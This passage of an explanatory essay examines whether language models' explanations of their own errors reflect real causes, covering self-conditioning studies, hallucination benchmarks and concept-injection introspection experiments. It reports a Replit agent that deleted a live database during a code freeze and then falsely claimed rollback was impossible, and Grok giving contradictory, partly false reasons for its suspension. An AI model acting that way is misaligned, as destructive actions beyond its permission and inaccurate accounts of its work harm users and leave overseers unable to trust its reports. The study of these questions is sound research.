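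With the replies blanked, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. This gives some support to Liu and colleagues. But the effects were large in both directions, since blanking the replies removes useful work as well as mistakes. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands for other software and fell by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies.

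On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because models can answer the same text differently even at a temperature of zero, and Li and colleagues compared the edited conversations with the original run rather than with a fresh run of the unedited one. But chance alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, and 303 against 195 is too uneven for that.

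Shortening the conversation does not explain the improvement either. In a sample of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, almost exactly as much as with the short replacement.

### Wrong references that come back

Hallucinations are harder to study this way, because few conversations about law or medicine have a single right answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up and reads the sources. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source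 does not exist or does not support it. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was real and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

Fan and colleagues used 500 of the 950 questions to limit costs. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 with reasoning were 54% and 38%. Both models date from late 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models now. In most of the errors, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

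Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* attributes this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first answer appeared again later. On the research questions, the share ranged from 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20% for GPT-5.2. The seven models tested together repeated 137 of 1,860 wrong references, or 7%.

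This is weaker evidence than the running totals. A model may repeat a false reference because it appears in the context, or because its weights make that reference likely whenever the subject comes up. The test would be to remove the reference from the history and see if it returns, but the study has no such comparison. Follow-up questions about a paper or a court case also tend to ask for more specific details, which are likely to be rarer in the training text, and that alone could raise the error rate in later turns.

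Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for similar carry-over in real conversations between users and chatbots. They had GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns from 150 conversations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag answers that an earlier reply had made worse. It flagged 104 turns (14%) in 59 of the conversations. In 27 of those turns, GPT-5.2 had repeated a false claim from an earlier reply. In 39, it had kept to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else.

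In one of their examples, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it was a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all the flagged problems in the three main categories disappeared. Part of this result was inevitable, since a model cannot copy a false fact or a line of code that is no longer there. But it counts against dilution as the cause, because the context was just as long.

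### Errors that earlier text does not explain

Models make many errors in their first answer, which is the most obvious evidence against this view. All 1,860 wrong references that Fan and colleagues counted came from first answers, before the model had written anything it could copy. GPT-5 Chat also found three Bs in "blueberry" in new conversations. Self-conditioning and consistency cannot explain how such errors begin.

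Even a first answer has a context, and the wording of the question alone can prompt a wrong answer, as in semantic illusions. In HalluHard, the questions came with an instruction to cite sources, which may have encouraged models to invent some.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions without any earlier conversation. Some were about real but obscure works of art and research papers, and others about works that did not exist. Models declined to answer more often when the work was made up and guessed more often when it was real. Both sets of questions followed the same templates, so the difference must come mainly from what the models had learned in training.

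On HalluHard's programming questions, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to invent things. The number of turns therefore cannot by itself explain how often a model hallucinates. More specific questions may be easier in programming, where the code is already in the context, and harder in law, where the model has to remember more details.

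Reasoning gives a model some protection against its earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The reasoning text did not refer back to those answers. In a separate test, GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 numbers in a single reply and was right at least 80% of the time, so a model can write a lot of text without its accuracy collapsing.

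However, the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the others when tasks came in pieces. This may be because the tasks differ. In the running total, every word and its number remain in the context, so a reasoning model can work out the sum again and ignore its old answers. But if a user has not yet mentioned the melting snowballs, the model cannot work out that detail by reasoning. The reasoning models' answers were also a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions that could mislead the model later.

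### "The long conversation primed me"

Earlier text is a good explanation for errors that depend on something specific in it, such as a false reference that reappears, a setting copied from old code, or a wrong answer repeated after several corrections. It could explain why ChatGPT kept saying that "seventeen" has three Es after its first reply, though the model could also have miscounted the same way each time. Earlier text would be a plausible cause of a slip such as "contribuves" if the same odd ending had appeared shortly before. It is a poor explanation for a wrong birthday or a miscounted letter at the start of a new chat.

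"The long conversation primed me" is a vaguer claim, because it does not specify which text mattered, or whether the harm came from the conversation's length, subject or mistakes. It is plausible in general, since length and earlier errors both lower accuracy in controlled experiments. But a higher error rate does not show which particular errors the conversation caused. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 20% of the time in a new chat and 30% of the time after a long conversation. If the conversation never prevents an error, it causes a third of the errors that follow it. The other two thirds would have happened anyway, and they may look exactly the same as the ones it caused.

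When Li and colleagues blanked all the model's earlier replies in failed conversations, about half of the conversations still failed. A model that blamed its earlier replies for every failure would have been wrong in many of those cases.

The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than it did with complete instructions. In 64% of the conversations, removing at least one reply improved the result, but there were about six replies to try in each, which made an improvement by chance more likely. On average, 58% of the replies made no difference when removed, and 11% made the result worse. When the researchers picked 60 edits with large effects and ran each of them twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Someone who edits a conversation and sees the error disappear therefore cannot be sure of the cause after one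 attempt.

The transcript is even less informative, because it shows that a conversation was long and contained mistakes, but not whether they influenced a particular answer. The activations might contain better evidence, though not in an obvious form. Li and colleagues found that the attention Qwen3-14B paid to a reply did not distinguish harmful replies from those that made no difference. Even an accurate report of where the model's attention had gone would therefore not identify which reply caused its error. Harmful replies did leave larger traces in the later activations, but no single measure worked across all the tasks.

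A model can also take responsibility for text it never wrote. Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with random passages, and in one conversation the model apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The passages made no sense in that conversation, so the apology was a sensible reading of the context.

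## The view that a self-explanation is only plausible text

GPT-5.2's apology for replies it had never written was the kind of text that usually follows a complaint about a mistake. Some researchers think every self-explanation is like this. In their view, a model asked why it made an error writes a plausible explanation, and the real cause of the error doesn't influence it. The explanation may still be true, but only by luck or because the model has read about errors of that kind.

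### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) introduced the word "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation of a model's output but has no basis in the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with "mechanismal" explanations, which people or programs derive by examining the model, its training data or its computation. LIME, for example, produces mechanismal explanations by changing parts of a program's input and measuring how the output responds. If a bank's scoring program rejects an applicant, LIME should point to whichever input caused the rejection, such as her postcode or her income. An exoplanation does not depend on the mechanism in this way.

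Sarkar, who works at Microsoft Research, notes that a model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. An accurate account of how the model produced an output would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations behind it. If the model cannot draw on that information while it writes, the explanation cannot reflect it. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single message may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced it.

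Sarkar's main example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with court cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. This shows the danger of relying on a chatbot's word, but it is a poor illustration of Sarkar's argument because the lawyer was asking about the world, not about the model. A correct answer required information about which cases exist, not access to ChatGPT's own activations. ChatGPT lacked that information both when it invented the case and when it confirmed it.

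### What the model can still reach

The argument depends on the premise that a model has no access to facts about its own prediction. Sarkar introduces this premise with "if" and then reasons as though it were true. He cites several studies in which models misdescribed their reasons, but he does not show that a model cannot access those facts.

This view is correct for some of the information in a self-explanation. A model has no list of its training documents, so it cannot look up which of them made "two" a likely answer. It uses its weights in every step of its computation, but it cannot read them as data.

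Activations are different, because the model can still draw on those from its original answer when it writes the explanation.

The order of the layers limits how much the model can use this. Suppose a model has 80 layers and computes the answer "two" in layer 70. When it later writes its explanation, each new position can read that result only from layer 71 onwards, which leaves ten layers to retrieve the information and turn it into words. A result from layer 20 would leave 60 layers. Results computed in early layers should therefore be easier to report than results computed in late ones, unless the model wrote the late result down, because written tokens go back in at the first layer.

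So Sarkar goes too far when he calls accurate self-explanation theoretically impossible. His argument does support the weaker claim that nothing in training teaches a model to use this access. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting explanations that people wrote, and those people were not describing the model's activations. In post-training, the people who rate an explanation usually cannot see the activations, so they can reward it only for sounding right. Some models may have learned to report on themselves anyway, and researchers have tested this by placing a concept in a model's activations and checking whether the model detects it.

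### The deleted database and the suspended chatbot

The technology journalist Benj Edwards made a related case for general readers in an August 2025 Ars Technica article, which Wired also published. He argued that people who ask a chatbot about its mistakes are questioning a model combined with instructions, filters and other software, though they imagine a single person who remembers what happened. The model may have no information about the other parts of the system. Its general descriptions of itself come mostly from training text, much of it about older models. Edwards added that the question affects the answer, so a worried user who asks whether everything is lost is more likely to be told that it is.

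One of his examples came from Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with the agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In posts from 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the data, but that the rollback had worked.

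The agent's statements after the deletion differed in what it would have needed to know:

| What the agent said | Where the evidence was | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| It had run a database command without permission | In the record of its own actions | Yes |
| A rollback was impossible | In Replit's documentation and systems | No |
| It had "panicked instead of thinking" | In its activations, if anywhere | Nobody has checked |

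The agent correctly reported what it had done, which a person could also have learned from the log. Its claim about rollbacks was a hallucination about Replit's product. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, attributed this to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documents, and said the company was changing the agent to search them. Edwards's suggestion that Lemkin's alarm drew out an alarming answer is compatible with this explanation but untested. Someone could test it by asking the agent about rollbacks many times, in anxious and in neutral wording, with and without the documents.

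The remark about panic, which Tom's Hardware quoted from the agent's answers to Lemkin, is the only one of the three that is fully a self-explanation, and it is also the hardest to assess. Fortune reports that the agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries. The empty results may have contributed to the deletion, and an experimenter could check this by rerunning the task with normal results. But "panicked" adds a motive that would make sense for a human programmer, and it is unclear what in the model's activations would make it true.

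False statements like the one about rollbacks can also spread. On 23 July, five days after Lemkin posted that the rollback worked, Hackaday (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Edwards's other example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers questions on the social network X. On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for what users said was less than half an hour. People then asked Grok why:

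- Grok told one user that X had suspended it over "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed. It told another that there had been no suspension and that the rumour was probably misinformation (Gizmodo (2025) quotes both replies).
- It told others that the cause was its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of this answer, but Prothom Alo's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports the same explanation.
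- In French it blamed its use of statistics on homicide and race, and in Portuguese it suggested "bugs or mass reports", according to BOOM.
- It told a reporter from the news agency AFP that an update in July had loosened its filters.

The denial was false. Some of the other answers could be true together, but X gave no official reason, so nobody outside the company can say which of them are true. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know why it had been suspended.

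He was probably right about that, because a decision to suspend an account is not recorded in a model's activations. Unless someone had put the reason into Grok's context, Grok could only guess or repeat what other people were saying. The Replit and Grok cases therefore support Edwards's practical advice to look for the answer somewhere other than the chatbot, but not the stronger claim that models cannot report on their own computation. The rollback feature and the suspension were not part of the models' computation.

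### Carrying the one

Grok's answers contradicted one another, so they could not all be true. A model can also give the same false explanation every time, and then only examining its internal computation can show that the explanation is false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains the best-known example. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95, using the same method they had used to find out why the model declined to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

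They found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit precisely. Suppose the rough path places the answer from 88 to 97 (a range used only for illustration). The other path adds the 6 and the 9 to get 15, so the answer must end in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, which here is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method also gives 95, so the researchers could not have known from the answer alone that the explanation was wrong.

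Anthropic suggests this happened because Claude learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written. But it had to learn to add without written steps, and since no text described how to do that inside a language model, training produced a method. If this is right, Claude's explanation was an imitation of human explanations and would have been the same however the model had calculated 95.

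The finding concerns one small model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could have missed a step that resembles carrying. The question was also ambiguous. Someone who asks "How did you get that?" in a maths lesson usually wants to see why the answer is correct, and carrying the one is a good reply. The researchers could have removed the ambiguity by telling the model that they wanted to know about its internal process, or by describing several methods and asking which one it had used.

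The main finding fits with other work on how models add. A study summarised by IAIFI, a research institute at MIT, found that models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral pattern in the activations, and add by manipulating it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, described a part of a model that computes several remainders at once. For the sum 36 + 59, it would compute a remainder of 1 when dividing by 2, 0 when dividing by 5, and 5 when dividing by 10. None of these methods is much like the one Claude described.

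### Six models explain a wrong guess

The addition study is about a correct answer, while *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examines explanations of errors. Lee took three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", and asked six models to match them to their writers: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Unexpectedly, the boy had written the most formal and hesitant answer, while the man had written about season tickets for ice hockey.

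The models also stated how confident they were and which cues they had used. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right answers and asked the model what had led to its choices. A program searched the replies for words beginning with "stereotyp". In the table, accuracy and confidence come from the blind condition, in which the models learned nothing about where the texts came from. The last column also includes two conditions that added a sentence of background or advice.

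| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would be 33% accurate. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, yet it mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model. It also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgment, and that self-explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

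The contrast between DeepSeek and Claude is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Claude matched all three texts correctly in 33 of its 36 blind sessions, so it rarely had an error to explain. DeepSeek matched all three in 3 of its 42 sessions, so it had more occasions to name a bias.

GPT-4o is a better comparison because it was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek and made similar mistakes. Each gave the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 blind sessions. But GPT-4o mentioned stereotyping in 2% of its explanations and DeepSeek in 60%. If both models made the error for the same reason, most or all of this difference must come from how each model tends to write about its mistakes. However, the two models might have had different reasons, or GPT-4o may have described the same bias in other words, which a search for one word stem would miss.

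DeepSeek's explanation could also be correct. Lee thinks the models took formal writing as a sign of maturity, and "stereotyping" is a fair name for that. But the model could have given this explanation without consulting its activations, because the context contained both the cues it cited and the right answers. Anyone who read that a model had attributed the boy's text to an adult because it sounded mature could have made the same diagnosis.

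The experiment also does not show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its diagnosis. Lee points out that every session started fresh, so an explanation in one session could not improve a guess in another. She suggests giving the model a new round in the same session after it has explained its error.

The study uses only three short texts on one topic in one language, and Lee chose them because they defied expectations. It has no human raters for comparison, and people might also have attributed the boy's answer to an adult. The word count does not show whether a model was saying that it had stereotyped or using the word in some other way.

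Telling a model that its correct matches were wrong, then asking what had misled it, would be more informative than a larger sample. If the model confessed to stereotyping just as readily as when it had been wrong, the accusation would be producing the confession. This is plausible because the models readily accepted blame, and only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. Admitting a mistake also does not prevent the next one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the familiar experience of a chatbot that concedes an error and then makes another.

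### How people report their own reasons

People also sincerely give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. The classic source is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

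Another of their studies resembles priming in a language model. Students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. This pair was meant to make them think of Tide. Across several such cues, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from about 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

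Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the cause. In support, they found that people who had only heard about an experiment gave much the same reasons as its participants. They also pointed out that a report can be accurate without introspection if the real cause is one that most people would think of.

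Other psychologists objected that the experiments compared groups, whereas each participant knew only their own case. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, then about half of those who said it after learning the word pairs were right to deny that the pairs had influenced them. The same problem affects a model that blames a long conversation for its error.

The comparison with language models holds for the basic pattern, since Claude's account of carrying the one and the students' reasons are both what an outsider would have guessed. The comparison also shows that a false explanation need not be a lie, or even a sign of unusual ignorance.

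Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people have private knowledge of their past, their attention and their feelings. For example, a student knows whether her mother used Tide detergent, and the experimenter does not. By contrast, a chatbot's user has seen nearly all the text in the model's context, so any private knowledge would have to come from the model's activations or from hidden instructions.

The theories also fit people better than they fit models. People explain themselves with theories of human behaviour, which a model learns from human writing and then applies to a different kind of system. This may be why chatbots speak of panic, carrying the one, or a slip of the tongue. People's mistakes about themselves are not evidence that models make the same mistakes, so researchers have to test this with experiments on models.

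### "It was tokenization"

"I miscounted because of tokenization" sounds more trustworthy than "I panicked", because it is a theory about language models and not about people. A model could still be repeating the articles it was trained on, so the explanation tells a user something about a particular error only if the model is more likely to give it when tokens were the cause than when they were not. In terms of odds,

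odds after the explanation = odds before × P(says "tokenization" | tokens were the cause) / P(says "tokenization" | they were not)

Suppose that tokenization causes half of a chatbot's miscounts (all figures here are invented). If the chatbot blames tokenization for 90% of its miscounts whatever their cause, the ratio is 90/90, or 1. Its explanation then gives the user no information about the error at hand, and the chance that tokenization caused the error stays at 50%. If the chatbot blames tokenization for 90% of the miscounts that tokenization caused and 30% of the others, the ratio is 90/30, or 3. The explanation is then informative, because it raises the chance to 75%.

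Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for letter-task errors, but it would not be hard to estimate. One way is to give a model words as single-character tokens, as Xu and Ma did, wait for it to miscount anyway, and ask why. Another is to edit the conversation so that the model appears to have written a wrong number, then ask it to explain the error. If it cites tokenization as often in these cases as it does after an ordinary miscount, it is repeating a standard explanation regardless of what caused the error.

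In a more expensive test, researchers could train two copies of a model, removing every discussion of tokens and letter counting from the training text of one. Both copies would process words as tokens and miscount letters for the same reasons. If only the copy trained on those discussions ever gave the tokenizer as the cause, the explanation must depend on them. This would not settle whether the other copy had some access to the cause, because a model might detect that its information about a word's letters was poor without having learned what a tokenizer is.

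## The view that models have some access to their own workings

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered models' activations and checked whether their reports about themselves changed to match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he concludes that some models can report on their own internal states, though unreliably. If he is right, a model's explanation of its own error could at least occasionally draw on the real cause.

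### Four criteria for introspection

According to Lindsey, a model introspects if it describes its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
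- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, before or while it reports this. Turning the state directly into words is not enough.

Suppose a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word and then says that it was unsure of them. The statement is accurate if the chatbot's activations held only weak information about the letters. It is grounded only if the chatbot would have said something else after a confident count. If the chatbot inferred that it was unsure from having already given two different numbers, the statement fails the internality criterion, since any reader could have drawn the same conclusion.

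Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate a model to make it more likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It naturally begins with "I am thinking about", then writes "love" because that is now the most likely word. The answer is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognise anything about itself before writing the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

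### Injecting a concept

To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the resulting list of numbers, v, to the activations h at one layer while the model worked on something else:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

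Another model graded the answers. An answer succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. Otherwise the model being tested might have written "bread" without detecting the injection, then inferred the injection from its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Lindsey saw no false alarms from any of the publicly released Claude models. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

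Naming the concept is the less surprising part of this result, because injecting "bread" strongly enough will make almost any model talk about bread. The model also had to notice that something was out of place, and nothing in the concept of bread indicates that.

The 20% rate is a best case, and the prompt had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it showed signs of introspection in only 2 of 50 trials with an injected thought. A user who asks about an error gives the model no more preparation than that. Lindsey also warns that models may invent the details they add, such as a remark that the injected thought felt "overly intense".

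He concedes that injection is artificial, since models never encounter it in training. The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than it would be for states that arise naturally.

### The objection that injection makes models say yes

Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same concepts during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. He also told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked, so it didn't have to claim a detection to mention the injected one. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

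*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, with the opposite result. Injection raised the score of "yes" over "no" just as much for questions like the one about breathing underwater as for the question about injected thoughts, so a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection. This shows that a model's "yes" is weak evidence of detection without such a control, though it does not refute Lindsey's result for Claude.

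In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Switching off the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

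The injection therefore seems to work by removing a default "no", much as a familiar name removed Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. This only partly answers the objection, because many of the gate features are also active when the model gives ordinary negative answers. Tests that do not ask for a yes or a no provide better evidence.

Macar and colleagues also found that post-training affects what models report. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. After post-training it gave no false reports, but it also missed most weak injections. When the researchers removed the part of the activations responsible for refusals, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. So a chatbot's statement that it cannot detect anything about its own state may also be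 a product of training. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) found that one model reached a detection rate of 95.5% after being trained for the task.

### When a model disowns a word

In these tests, the injected concept is still in the activations when the model answers, whereas a user asks about an error after the model has made it. Lindsey came closer to the user's situation by creating an apparent mistake.

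Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and immediately give the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, a technique called prefilling. After a sentence about a ticking clock, for example, the transcript might show that the model had answered "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically called it an accident, which was correct because they had not produced the word.

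A reader of the transcript could have reached the same conclusion, because bread has nothing to do with clocks. The model might have done the same by rereading the sentence, or it might have used its activations from just before the answer, which contained a prediction of what it was about to write.

To find out which, Lindsey injected the concept of the prefilled word while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared. The visible text hadn't changed, so if the model were only rereading it, it should have denied meaning the word as often as before. But Opus 4.1 was now less likely to deny that it had meant the word. In the examples Lindsey gives, it said that it had meant the word and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

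Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words and compared the effect with that of injecting an unrelated concept. Injecting the matching concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model was using its earlier activations and not just responding to the added concept of "bread". Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. It did not work at the layer that had been best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

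This experiment gives some support to the "slip of the tongue" explanation. A prefilled word resembles an unlucky draw in sampling, because in both cases the context contains a token that the model had given a low probability. If a model calls such a token a slip, its explanation could be accurate.

However, a model can easily disown a random word such as "bread", while "two" is a plausible answer to almost any question about letters. A harder test would use answers the model sampled normally. Researchers could record the probability of each answer, ask the model whether it had meant that answer, and check whether it disowned low-probability answers more often than equally plausible ones to which it had given a high probability.

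The experiment also shows that a model can use its activations to report whether it meant a word without being able to explain why. After the injection, the model's claim that it had meant the word depended on its activations, as grounding requires, but the claim was false because Lindsey had planted the concept and written the word. The model made up the reason it gave, since it had no access to the injection that had put the concept in its activations.

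In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models can detect a past state. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier turn and stopped the injection before the model wrote its answer. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, the model detected only 0.3% of the injections by default, although its intermediate layers showed signs of them. The detection rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works.

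### Components that control the report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) introduced a test in which they showed a model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered token or with "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue. The test did not need a model as grader, and it avoided yes-or-no questions because Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, had found that a general shift towards "yes" explained part of the success on simpler tests.

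| Model | Correct token, when one was altered | "None", when none was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time, and a tendency to say yes would not improve those odds. But the models were not reliable. Llama reported a change in 37% of the runs that had none, and this rose to 87% when the labels were digits in random order. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary tests, so the models would probably do worse on concepts chosen at random.

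Zou and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible by copying the outputs of selected heads from one run into another. They found 32 "gate heads" in each model's middle layers that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which token the model names. In one experiment, they gave the gate heads outputs from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%.

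When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models reported fewer changes, even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have information about its own state and still answer "none".

Some concepts were much easier to locate than others, and the size of the change explained only a small part of the difference. The main change that the gate heads read was 8% to 22% larger for the easier concepts, but the heads' search requests responded to it 20% to 80% more strongly. This suggests that a model may fail to report a large internal change if its gate heads are poorly matched to it.

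These models are small, and Zou and colleagues tested only one injection layer and strength in each. Their task is also much simpler than explaining an error. A model that correctly identifies the sixth token has located a change, but it has not explained what caused it or how it affected an answer.

### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that even detection is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. In Lindsey's design, a model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials where he altered them, so a model can succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone.

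Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also often reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was strange. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulative prompt and no intervention. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of intervention apart.

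This is a serious problem for self-explanations, which are useful only if they distinguish causes in the context from causes in the activations. A model that confuses the two could attribute an error to its own uncertainty when a leading question caused it. It is unknown whether Claude would do better, since researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter the activations of the models Lindsey used.

Singh and colleagues also object that accuracy cannot prove introspection in a strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without representing anything about itself. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the report depends on an internal change and does not just translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Even a simple program's warning would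 help a person check an answer if it appeared only after an internal fault, but these models also give warnings when the prompt is strange.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying which concept it contained, and that they often make one up. Lindsey saw something similar when he injected the reverse of a concept's pattern, which has no obvious meaning, and models reported detecting words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". A chatbot might likewise correctly report that something went wrong but invent the reason.

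### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which contents of the activations a model can report at all. For every token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the score of that token, now or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 passages:

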